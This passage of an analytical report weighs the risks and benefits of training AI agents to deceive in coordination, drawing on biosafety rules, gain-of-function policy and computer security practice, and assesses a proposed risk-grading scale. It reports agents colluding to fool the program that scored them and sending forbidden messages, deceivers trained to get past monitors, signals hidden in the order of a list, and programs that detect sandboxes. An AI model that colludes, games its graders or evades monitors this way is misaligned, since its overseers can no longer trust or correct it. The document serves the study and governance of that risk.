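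But these findings mostly concern single models in artificial situations. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how researchers threaten a model with shutdown or give it chances to evade oversight, and calls these set-ups stress tests rather than ordinary interactions. A model that lies under such pressure may still be bad at coordinating lies with another model.

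The Hugging Face incident is more relevant because hundreds of agents cooperated in it without permission. Wijk and colleagues found that, without being asked, the agents worked together to fool the program that scored their tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. But the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and the faked command outputs in their records were small tests that were easy to notice.

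Training still seems to have contributed, and OpenAI suspects that its teamwork exercises played a part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), severe forms of the forbidden communication became more common over one training run, and training also reinforced some complex kinds of cheating. Developers can change how they train models, and Anthropic reportedly left out the training it blamed for the vending machine cartels. If these explanations are right, it is too strong to call group deception inevitable.

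Deliberate training also goes further, as when it taught the werewolf players in Xu and colleagues' study to invent evidence and defend each other. Someone may eventually train agents to do this outside games, whatever researchers decide. If so, creating the capability early would give defenders more time, but a leak would give attackers the same head start. The inevitability argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for group deception, but it is a reason to create the capability only if preparation requires it.

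### What a detector needs

Starace and colleagues write that nobody can develop detection methods without having constructed a deceptive system, and they base this on a comparison with antiviral research. But studying something is different from constructing it. Virologists can study natural viruses, and the equivalent in AI would be to study deception in existing models.

It's hard to know when existing models are deceiving. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label honest or deceptive, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that such examples are lacking. One reason is that models readily play roles. When asked who was likely to have written the instructions in one honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Labelling is easy when a model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive,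 but a detector tested only on such cases might miss models that don't write their plans down.

Researchers can still learn a lot from agents prompted to collude. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude. On a different task, where agents hid messages in innocent-looking text, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions.

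A probe could also score well by detecting the instruction to collude, whatever the agent then decides. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore includes agents that received the same instruction and refused it. In another test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into the model, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probes still identified these agents, even from messages written before the agents said anything suspicious in public.

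That last test supports the second premise, since it required a trained example. But it gave the agents a goal, not a skill. A detector may need examples of agents willing to collude, without needing agents that have become good at it through thousands of games. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used a similarly narrow design. The two models it trained would be of little use to a fraudster, since they learned to give wrong answers to mathematics questions with a harmful purpose and to keep answering ordinary ones correctly.

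Trained examples also have problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* questions whether a model that misbehaves on hearing a trigger phrase is trying to deceive, since it may only have a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and co-authors in which findings about the insides of such models depended strongly and unpredictably on how the models had been trained. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* suggests using many kinds of model organism, which should make results more reliable but would also leave a laboratory with more models to guard.

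### What containment would have to achieve

The third premise is true only if a laboratory can contain the running agents, their weights, and the method and data, and can keep the trait out of later models. Its barriers would have to withstand several agents working together, including attempts to mislead whoever monitors them. The barriers would also have to outlast the project, because the weights may stay dangerous after the funding ends and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

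No laboratory can guarantee all of this, and the argument doesn't require a guarantee. A small chance of escape may be acceptable if the likely harm is limited and the research is valuable enough, but not if researchers could learn almost as much from a safer experiment.

### The gain-of-function objection

Biologists have had this argument about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The disputed experiments make viruses more transmissible or virulent. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues against them, starting from the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of research ethics. The Code requires that an experiment's benefits be unobtainable by other means and that its risks not exceed its humanitarian importance.

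They then estimate the risk. American laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level have about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

An infected worker has at least a 10 percent chance of starting an extensive outbreak, which puts the programme's overall risk of causing one at roughly 2 percent or more. That risk is high, given that the outbreak could become a pandemic.

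Lipsitch and Galvani also doubt the benefits. Some mutations helped one strain of bird flu bind to human cells but had no such effect in other strains, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. Researchers who study a virus made in a laboratory may therefore learn little about the next one to emerge in nature. Lipsitch and Galvani conclude that researchers would learn more from safer methods, such as experiments on single viral proteins.

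Applied to AI, the objection is that researchers would create a danger that might otherwise never exist and expose people to the risk without their consent. Their findings might also apply only to the agents they trained. The effects of Zhang and colleagues' Minion training varied widely between models, which gives some support to this last concern.

The comparison is limited because a virus can spread from a single infected worker without anyone's help, while a copied model needs a person or a capable agent to run it. *Gain-of-Function Research* distinguishes accidents from malicious use and suggests that accidents may be easier to measure. Nobody has measured an accident rate for deceptive agents, and malicious use seems the greater worry for models trained on games. A calculation like Lipsitch and Galvani's would therefore consist mostly of guesses, though this uncertainty doesn't show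 that the risk is small.

### When companies are building it anyway

The usual reply is that AI differs from virology because companies are already building the dangerous technology. A modified virus may never exist unless a laboratory makes it, whereas agents that cooperate, persuade and bargain will exist because they are useful. OpenAI says that it already trains and deploys agents that communicate with one another. If such agents will be built anyway, it would be reckless not to study how they can go wrong.

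This reply works when the research reproduces what companies already do. For example, researchers could train two small models, only one of them with exercises in delegating work to other agents, and compare how often each colludes. The experiment would add little to the danger, and the result could change how companies train their products.

The reply is much weaker for a pair of agents that researchers reward for deceiving people together. Companies build some of the component abilities, but there is little sign that they are optimising the combination for general use. Even if one company were, that wouldn't justify giving the capability to people who couldn't have built it themselves. The reply also depends on the findings reaching developers early enough to be useful.

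*Model Organisms of Misalignment* considers the objection that its programme would create models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. It answers that models at the time were too weak to do serious harm and that nobody should release the altered ones publicly. This was reasonable in 2023, but after agents broke into an outside company in July 2026, it no longer holds for the most capable models, though it still holds for small ones.

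### Safer designs for the same question

The fourth premise is often judged against doing nothing, which overstates the benefit of the research. Suppose a monitor developed with fully trained deceivers would catch 90 of 100 colluding pairs, and one developed by a safer method would catch 85. The riskier method's added benefit is only five pairs, which must justify all of its additional risk.

A safer method does not have to answer the same scientific question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, points out that different experiments can promote the same values. If the aim is to protect managers from colluding office agents, one alternative is to have a system unconnected to the agents check the underlying records, which may help even if no one detects a lie.

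Some questions, however, require a detector. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a monitor can detect when one office agent knowingly confirms another's false report. The laboratory could investigate this in at least six ways.

Reading existing transcripts is the option that takes the fewest resources. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident. Such records show what agents did when nobody had scripted their collusion, and reading them creates no new capability, although any working attacks they describe need to be kept secure. But there was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Since the agents in the incident rarely tried to deceive people, the laboratory would also find few cases like its false report. It also could not replay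 an incident with a less helpful partner to see whether the lie depended on the partner's support.

A laboratory can prompt one agent to file a false report, vary whether a second agent is willing to confirm it, and include agents that refuse. This adds little risk, since the weights don't change and anyone with access to the model could write a similar prompt. It is uncertain whether agents that lie on request resemble agents that lie without being asked.

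To find out, the laboratory could train a small model to confirm an ally's false reports without being told to, saving copies during training to see when the behavior appears. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends giving a model a lot of help to misbehave at first and gradually reducing it, because the amount of help needed indicates how far the model is from misbehaving without any. This is the first design that produces weights worth stealing. A small model would be bad at deceiving people, but somebody could use the same training data on a stronger one.

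Games with a fixed list of moves allow much more intensive training, and agents trained on them are arguably safer than small language models. Starace and colleagues describe two such agents. One, by Aitchison and co-authors, predicts how each possible move would change the other players' beliefs about its role, then picks a move that helps it win without revealing that role. The other, Solly, by Dewey and co-authors, learned a simplified form of Liar's Poker by playing against itself, and used one kind of bid to bluff more often than people do. Neither agent can write text, such as an email to a manager. Researchers could put two allied players in such a game and watch how deception adapts to a detector over many rounds, but they would not learn whether a monitor can recognise a lie in ordinary prose.

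*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether researchers should treat any test that uses natural language, or anything more complex than a simple grid-world, as suspect. Banning such tests would go too far, since monitors have to read language. Treating them as suspect seems a sensible default for research on strategy alone.

A laboratory could also train only the honest agents, which check reports, and use fixed models to tell the lies. Zhang and colleagues' results with villager agents suggest that this can work, at least within one game. It also produces a defence that people can use. The honest agents need their own weights so that they don't learn to deceive as well. Even then, they may become more persuasive, and someone who stole them could use them to train liars. Their main weakness is that they have only faced liars that never adapted to them.

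Full training of both sides removes that weakness. The deceivers can try thousands of ways past the monitor, and the pair may develop signals that no researcher would have thought of. If the monitor still works, researchers have much better reason to trust it. But the laboratory then has agents that have practised deceiving together in ordinary language, and perhaps also a record of how to defeat the monitor.

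Researchers can reduce this risk by training both sides fully in a game with fixed moves, then testing the resulting tactics with prompted agents in an invented office. The only advantage of full training in free language over this combination is that it shows how deceivers adapt their wording. Learning this could be worth the risk if somebody plans to rely on the monitor against agents that can learn from its verdicts. The risk seems hard to justify for a team that only wants better negotiators or Werewolf players.

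## How biology and computer security handle dangerous research

A laboratory that runs a dangerous experiment has to choose precautions that match the danger. Biologists have had formal rules for this since the 1970s, and a dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 tested those rules in public. Computer security researchers, who study hostile programs and exploitable flaws, have fewer rules. But the programs they have to contain are easier to copy than a biological virus and sometimes behave differently when watched, which makes them more like deceptive agents.

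### How biosafety levels work

A biosafety level is one of four grades of laboratory precaution for work with biological agents such as bacteria and viruses. Each level adds to the precautions of the one below. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe the levels in a joint manual.

| Level | Typical agent | Added practice | Added equipment | Added to the building |
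|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food, care with sharp objects | Coats and gloves as needed | A sink and a door |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Training for the particular agent, limited entry during work | Biosafety cabinet for work that makes splashes or spray | A means of sterilising waste |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Controlled entry at all times, sterilisation of all waste | Cabinet for all open work, often respirators | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
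| 4 | Ebola virus | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets with built-in gloves | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered exhaust air |

A biosafety cabinet is an enclosed, ventilated workspace that filters its exhaust air. At biosafety levels 1 and 2, safety depends mostly on how people work. From level 3 up, the building is also a barrier, because air flows into the laboratory through any gap in the door, not out.

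The manual recommends levels for common microbes, but no central office assigns a level to every experiment. The scientist in charge assesses the planned work, and a biosafety committee at the institution reviews that assessment and can require stricter containment. The level depends on the task as well as the microbe. A laboratory can test patients' blood for HIV at level 2, but the manual recommends level 3 for growing the virus in large quantities.

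A separate scale, the risk group, grades the microbe itself by the danger it poses to people. Risk groups are a natural starting point for choosing a biosafety level, but they work less well when researchers alter the microbe, because the altered version may behave differently from the one that experts graded. In a draft biosafety policy, NIH (2026) asks the public whether risk groups are still useful in such cases. AI laboratories face the same problem. A small open model that is harmless when they download it may not be harmless after they train it on thousands of games of Werewolf.

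The manual is advisory, so it binds laboratories mainly through the conditions of their grants. Stricter rules apply to "select agents", a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins that includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories that hold them must register with the federal government, put their staff through security checks and accept inspections.

### Accidents and theft

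Biosafety levels mostly address accidents. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure or release in legitimate research, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release.

Preventing accidents and preventing theft call for different measures. A lab needs inward airflow and intact gloves to guard against accidents, but it also needs measures such as background checks to reduce the risk that an employee walks out with a vial. The two goals sometimes conflict. For example, a sign on the door that names the microbe inside helps both firefighters and thieves.

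The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, show why good biosafety is not enough. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from someone with authorised access to the laboratory. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about AI tools for biology, where insiders can bypass the checks and monitoring that stop outsiders.

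Research on deceptive agents needs both kinds of protection, because an agent escaping its sandbox is roughly a biosafety problem and an employee copying the weights is a biosecurity problem.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

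Both teams used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's team gave H5N1 a few chosen mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, so that the variants best suited to ferrets took over. The resulting virus spread through the air between animals in neighbouring cages. Kawaoka's team took the gene for one surface protein from H5N1, mutated it, and put it into the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. This hybrid also spread through the air.

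The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions but withholding the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to give the details to people who needed them.

Supporters of this advice argued that the experiments were a recipe for a pandemic. Opponents replied that health officials needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. They also doubted that the details would stay secret once hundreds of officials and scientists in many countries had them. Nobody had a working system for sharing the details selectively.

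In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the advisory board considered revised versions and reversed its advice, approving Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One reason was that Fouchier's revision made clear that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

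The board had new information, so its change of mind was not unreasonable. But the close vote on Fouchier's paper shows that experts who read the same manuscript disagreed about how dangerous and how useful it was.

The timing was a bigger problem. When the board first gave its advice, the viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts. Withholding a few pages could only have made the work harder to repeat. The board's advice also had no legal force. By contrast, the Dutch government legally required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final manuscript abroad, and it granted him one.

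AI researchers would have even less time, because they often post a paper and its code online on the same day, before any journal editor has seen either. So a laboratory that wants to keep a training method from the public but share it with people who build defences needs to decide before training begins who will get it.

### From a funding pause to a ban

Accidents in 2014 led to the next change. CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a government storeroom, and a CDC laboratory sent out a mild flu strain accidentally contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made it harder to trust that even the best laboratories could contain one.

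In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review system for such projects replaced it.

A broader policy followed in 2024. It combined two systems of oversight, one for dual-use research and one for research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order says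 that dangerous gain-of-function research could cause widespread deaths and that oversight under the previous administration was insufficient.

According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH then terminated funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended funding for all other such research until a new policy was ready.

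The new policy came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. First, it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
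2. weakening immunity or vaccination against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Second, the research could significantly harm society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture. The federal government will not fund research that meets both conditions. It may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes, but only after a review to make sure the ban doesn't cover the work.

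The review starts with the lead scientist, who decides whether a proposal might fall under the policy and confirms this in writing. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan for reducing the risk. A single national review body, independent of the project, then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If funded research later turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

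Under the new policy, even a level 4 laboratory cannot get federal money for a banned experiment. This differs from the thinking behind biosafety levels, which match the precautions to the danger, so that in principle a good enough laboratory can do almost anything. The plan for reducing risk has to change the experiment so that it doesn't produce the dangerous result. The US government says the plan is not a way of allowing the dangerous work to go ahead.

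Many details are still missing. Agencies have until mid-November to publish guidance, and projects NIH has flagged remain on hold until it sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### Too broad and too narrow

The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, one of the society's officers, would rather spend money on facilities and training than prohibit research that helps to detect and treat disease. NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, had already said in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the 2025 order threatened crucial research, though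 it saw promise in some parts.

Other experts welcome the policy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against risky virology, approves of its ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy does seem to ban them, since those experiments produced the fourth and fifth outcomes on the list.

The worry about breadth has some basis. Plenty of ordinary research changes which species a virus infects, for example when scientists adapt a human virus to mice to test a drug. Such work falls outside the ban only if it could not have significant negative consequences. Whether research is banned therefore depends mostly on this second condition, which reasonable experts could judge differently, as the vote on Fouchier's paper showed.

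Older rules avoided this problem by using lists. The 2012 US policy on dual-use research covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. It is easy to check whether a microbe is on a list, but a list misses any dangerous microbe that nobody thought to include. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) describes the new policy as a shift from lists to risk. The policy could therefore apply to any biological agent, including those a list would miss, but its scope is less certain.

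The policy has other gaps. It exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. A scientist could design a dangerous virus on a computer without breaking the rule, as long as nobody plans to make it. The ban covers only federal funding. Institutions that receive federal money must report similar work paid for by others, but a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The US government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation.

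NIH's current biosafety guidelines cover work with artificially recombined or synthesised genetic material, so an experiment on a natural microbe can fall outside them even if the microbe is deadly. The August 2026 draft would extend the guidelines to all biohazards, including at institutions where NIH pays for only some of the research.

Enforcement is another weak point. Under the new process, scientists first judge their own proposals, and each year the national body may audit up to 25 percent of the cases in which they said the policy did not apply. Even if it audited that many without error, it would miss three out of four false denials. The penalties are serious, however. Mondaq adds that false statements may lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses from people who obtain federal money dishonestly. Chan and colleagues report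 that international committees trying to prevent misuse of biotechnology lack money and strong means of enforcement.

### Studying hostile software

Computer security researchers have to run malicious software to find out what it does. They usually run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can return to a saved state afterwards. The virtual machine sits on a network with no route to the outside. Many malicious programs do nothing interesting without an internet connection, so researchers often have a second machine imitate the internet by answering the program's requests. They then record which files the program changes and which addresses it tries to reach.

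Some malware authors anticipate these methods and write programs that look for signs of a virtual machine, such as the names of simulated hardware or a mouse that never moves, and do nothing harmful if they find any. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded money to unlock them, may have included such a check. Before spreading, each copy contacted a meaningless, unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address to track infections and unintentionally halted the attack.

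Hutchins suspected that the program was meant to detect research laboratories, where an imitation internet answers every request. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain the odd design. Laboratories that isolate a program need a realistic environment to see what it would do, and any unrealistic detail can let the program detect the laboratory.

Isolation can also fail in the other direction. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers had no connection to the internet. It probably got in on USB sticks, which people can carry in and out of a network that has no outside connection.

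Deceptive agents make both problems worse. A malicious program can only make the checks its author wrote into it, while an agent may think of new ones while it runs. Language models sometimes guess that they are being tested, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it attributed an honesty benchmark to an AI safety researcher. Two agents could also compare what they have noticed.

### Disclosing flaws and keeping tests secret

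Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software face a problem like the one in the bird flu dispute, because publishing the flaw warns users but also helps attackers. The common solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If they miss the deadline, the team publishes anyway, because a maker with no deadline might never fix the flaw.

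This works because somebody can fix the flaw, but it also depends on users installing the fix. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly known about for years and kept for its own operations. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but the attack hit computers whose owners had not installed it. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published what it said were the agency's tools, including one that exploited the flaw. A dangerous method had leaked from an organisation with every reason to guard it.

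The law has gradually become more permissive toward this kind of research. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires product makers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Neither creates inspections like those for laboratories that hold select agents.

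Security researchers sometimes withhold test material as well as details of flaws. When an independent laboratory compares antivirus products, it keeps some malware samples from the makers until the test is over. Otherwise a maker could train its product to recognise those samples, and the product would score well without being any better at catching new malware. Many researchers also share live malware samples only with people they trust.

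For simpler checks, antivirus makers agreed long ago to treat one harmless 68-character file as if it were malware. Anyone can use it to check whether their antivirus software raises an alert, and it does no damage if it gets out. But the test shows only that detection is switched on, not whether the product would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

### The fields side by side

| | Biology | Computer security | Training agents to deceive together |
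|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory must hold | Organisms, samples, dangerous methods | Malware, unfixed flaws, attack tools | Running agents, weights, data and methods, habits that could pass into later models |
| How copies arise | Growth from a sample, or synthesis followed by skilled laboratory work | Copying a file | Copying a file, or retraining with a known method |
| Can researchers measure the hazard? | Partly, from infections and animal experiments | Partly, from the systems that a flaw affects | Poorly; most tests are games |
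| Can the subject look for a way out? | No, though it can evolve | Only in ways its author programmed | Yes, within its abilities |
| Who inspects? | Institutional committees, and federal inspectors for select agents | Usually only the employer | Usually only the employer, if anyone |
| What has legal force? | Select agent rules, grant conditions | Computer crime laws, some duties on makers | No rules written for this research; general AI and computer crime laws may apply |

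As the table's last column shows, a deceptive agent is as easy to copy as malware, and its hazard is harder to measure than a virus's. It may also look for a way out on its own, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Research on such agents has weaker outside supervision than research on viruses or malware.

### What carries over to deceptive agents

The most useful idea in the new American policy is to classify research by its outcome, not its stated purpose. An AI rule written this way would cover research that is intended to make agents better at misleading others together, does so, or risks doing so. It would therefore apply even to teams that say they study social intelligence. Biology's third outcome, escaping detection, has an obvious counterpart in agents that become harder to monitor. The four-level grading by Starace and colleagues is one attempt to assess the risk of such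 outcomes.

A duty to stop and report is especially suitable for AI laboratories, because they could apply this kind of rule more precisely than biologists can. They can test the same model before and after training, and examine copies saved during training. Xu and colleagues' werewolves began defending each other within three cycles, although the researchers had not set out to teach them this. Under a rule like the American one, a team that saw something similar in agents with access to real email would have to pause and tell somebody outside the project.

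Review before the experiment matters in AI research for the same reason as in biology. A deceptive model can be stolen as soon as its first copy is saved, long before there is a paper to review. Changing the experiment also applies, since a laboratory has less to guard if its agents choose from a fixed list of moves instead of using free language.

Biology's physical barriers, such as airlocks and filters, work because a virus has to leave the room to do harm and is hard to copy without equipment. Biologists also benefit from obstacles outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks related to making a virus, so practical skill was still a barrier. They also call DNA synthesis a critical control point, because a digital design has to become a physical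 molecule before it can infect anybody, and suppliers can screen orders.

These obstacles are not permanent. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that experts have overstated the importance of practical skill, and they warn that AI can disguise dangerous sequences from screening. But a deceptive agent faces hardly any such obstacles. A model that can talk someone into sending money needs no laboratory, and a computer to run it on is easy to rent. A leak of the model's weights therefore matters more, because fewer barriers remain after it.

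A small change can make a useful method dangerous. Chan and colleagues recount an example from biology, in which researchers had a model that designed drugs and penalised toxic ones. When they rewarded toxicity instead, it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Zhang and colleagues' reward for influence has a similar switch between villagers and werewolves. Somebody would still have to make the molecules, but the werewolf model would be ready to use.

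Leaving dangerous material out of the training data does not reliably prevent misuse either. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. If a laboratory published a model trained only to play honest villagers, someone could likewise train it further to lie. Because Evo 2 gained only a modest ability, exclusion may still slow people down, but laboratories would still need to decide carefully which weights to publish.

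Biology's lists of dangerous agents would work badly for AI models, because anyone with a model's weights can change it in an afternoon and give it a new name, whereas Ebola virus remains Ebola virus from year to year. Grant conditions are also less effective than in biology, because some of the teams that train AI agents on social deduction games include staff of Microsoft, Alibaba or ByteDance, which do not need public money for this work. Rules that depend on public funding would reach university groups first and could miss the companies with the strongest models.

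Laboratories can follow computer security in using an isolated network and an imitation internet, and in restoring a clean state after each run. They should also assume that agents may recognise the set-up, so good behaviour inside it is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Agents scripted to collude are the counterpart of the harmless test file. They are an easy way to check that a monitor works at all, but they can't show much more than that.

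Coordinated disclosure, as used in computer security, also works for some findings about AI agents that collude. Suppose researchers discover that two agents can get past a company's monitor by hiding signals in the order of items in a list. They can tell the company, give it 90 days to change the monitor, and then publish. This is an ordinary security flaw, and keeping the details secret for a while protects users.

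Researchers might discover a pattern of conversation that two agents can use to reliably persuade people to trust a false investment. No company could fix this weakness with a software update. Banks might add a check on large payments, and the public might learn to recognise the trick, but neither change would be complete within 90 days. If the researchers followed the deadline used for software, they would publish the method while most people were still vulnerable to it. As with the bird flu research, they would need to work out who can use the details for defence and whether a general warning would be enough for everyone else.

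Restricted test sets are easier to adopt. A laboratory that has recorded agents deceiving together could publish some of the recordings and withhold others for testing monitors. Withholding these would stop developers from tuning a monitor to the test and deny would-be fraudsters some training data. But outsiders couldn't check the results, so at least one independent group would need access to the withheld recordings.

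## Grading deception research by risk

In March 2026, Starace and colleagues proposed the Deception Research Levels (DRL), an AI counterpart to biosafety levels that runs from 1 (minimal risk) to 4 (maximum risk). They want the levels to fill a gap in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that cause significant harm by deceiving people but exempts research carried out before a system reaches the market.

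### How a project gets its level

The first of three grading steps is to check whether the system deceives at all, using Ward's three conditions. Honest persuasion and mistakes fall outside the scale. The villagers that Zhang and colleagues trained, which voted out between 62 and 91 percent of the werewolves they faced, apparently do too. Excluding the villagers is reasonable, but it also exempts their training method, which someone could use to train werewolves.

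Next, the grader scores the research from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, imagining that somebody misuses it or releases it without safeguards.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar implication | No ethical pillar, or minimal effect | One or two partly compromised | Several compromised | All five compromised or actively undermined |
| Severity | Inconvenience at most | Moderate, recoverable harm | Significant harm, possibly lasting | Critical, irreversible or cascading harm |
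| Reversibility | Immediate correction | Reversible with effort | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
| Scale | One person | Up to a small group | A community or platform | Society, or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | General public, no targeting | General public, bounded context | May affect vulnerable people | Deliberately exploits vulnerable people |

The five pillars come from AI4People, a 2018 ethical framework. They are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (leaving people to make their own decisions), justice, and explicability (people being able to understand a system and hold somebody responsible for it).

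The last step is to take the highest of the five scores as the level:

level = max(pillars, severity, reversibility, scale, vulnerability)

A project with four 1s and one 3 is therefore at level 3. When the scores cluster near a boundary, Starace and colleagues suggest leaning towards the higher level if the deception works on real material, such as actual legislation, and not only in an artificial setting like a card game.

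Severity measures how bad the worst case would be, regardless of how likely it is. A DRL level therefore grades hazard, unlike Lipsitch and Galvani's estimate for flu laboratories, which multiplied probabilities. Projects can be graded this way even when no accident rates are available, but two projects at the same level can differ greatly in how likely they are to hurt anyone.

### What each level requires

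Every level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds its own.

| Level | Typical research | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception that ends with an immediate reveal, or can't work outside its setting | Ethics approval, with review by other departments where relevant; consent from human subjects; privacy rules; a written account of the deceptive mechanism, its purpose and its limits; comments in the code; disclosure to participants and in publications |
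| 2 | Longer deception in a bounded setting that participants have agreed to, by a process that could transfer | An isolated repository that logs access; a history of changes; sensitive methods kept apart from public code; papers that generalise the details and discuss dual use; ethics review for the particular setting; fresh review if the project grows |
| 3 | Deception that transfers directly, may emerge unpredictably, or extends beyond one sandbox | Detection and mitigation developed alongside the capability; registration, a named lead researcher and progress reports; outside review and a security review before publication; behaviour logs and markers that show when the mechanism is active; automatic stopping thresholds, hard limits on actions and a way to revoke access and delete weights; redaction or staged release where needed |
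| 4 | Deception optimised to evade detection, or able to cause irreversible or cascading harm | Named and vetted staff with background checks; full methods only for those who need them; physical and digital access logs; notice to government; an outside security audit with penetration tests; minimum standards for detection and mitigation; mandatory redaction, and possibly no publication; monitoring for misuse afterwards, with a promise to publish countermeasures |

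The list covers paperwork and publication well but is rather weak on containment. At level 2, Starace and colleagues describe research in sandboxed or consenting environments, but they don't require any particular barrier around the running agents. Hard limits on what agents may do begin only at level 3. The level 4 audit can be done as late as just before publication or deployment, which is too late to protect the first copies of the model. A laboratory that follows the scale should therefore put some of these measures in place before training starts.

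### Why stated intent doesn't count

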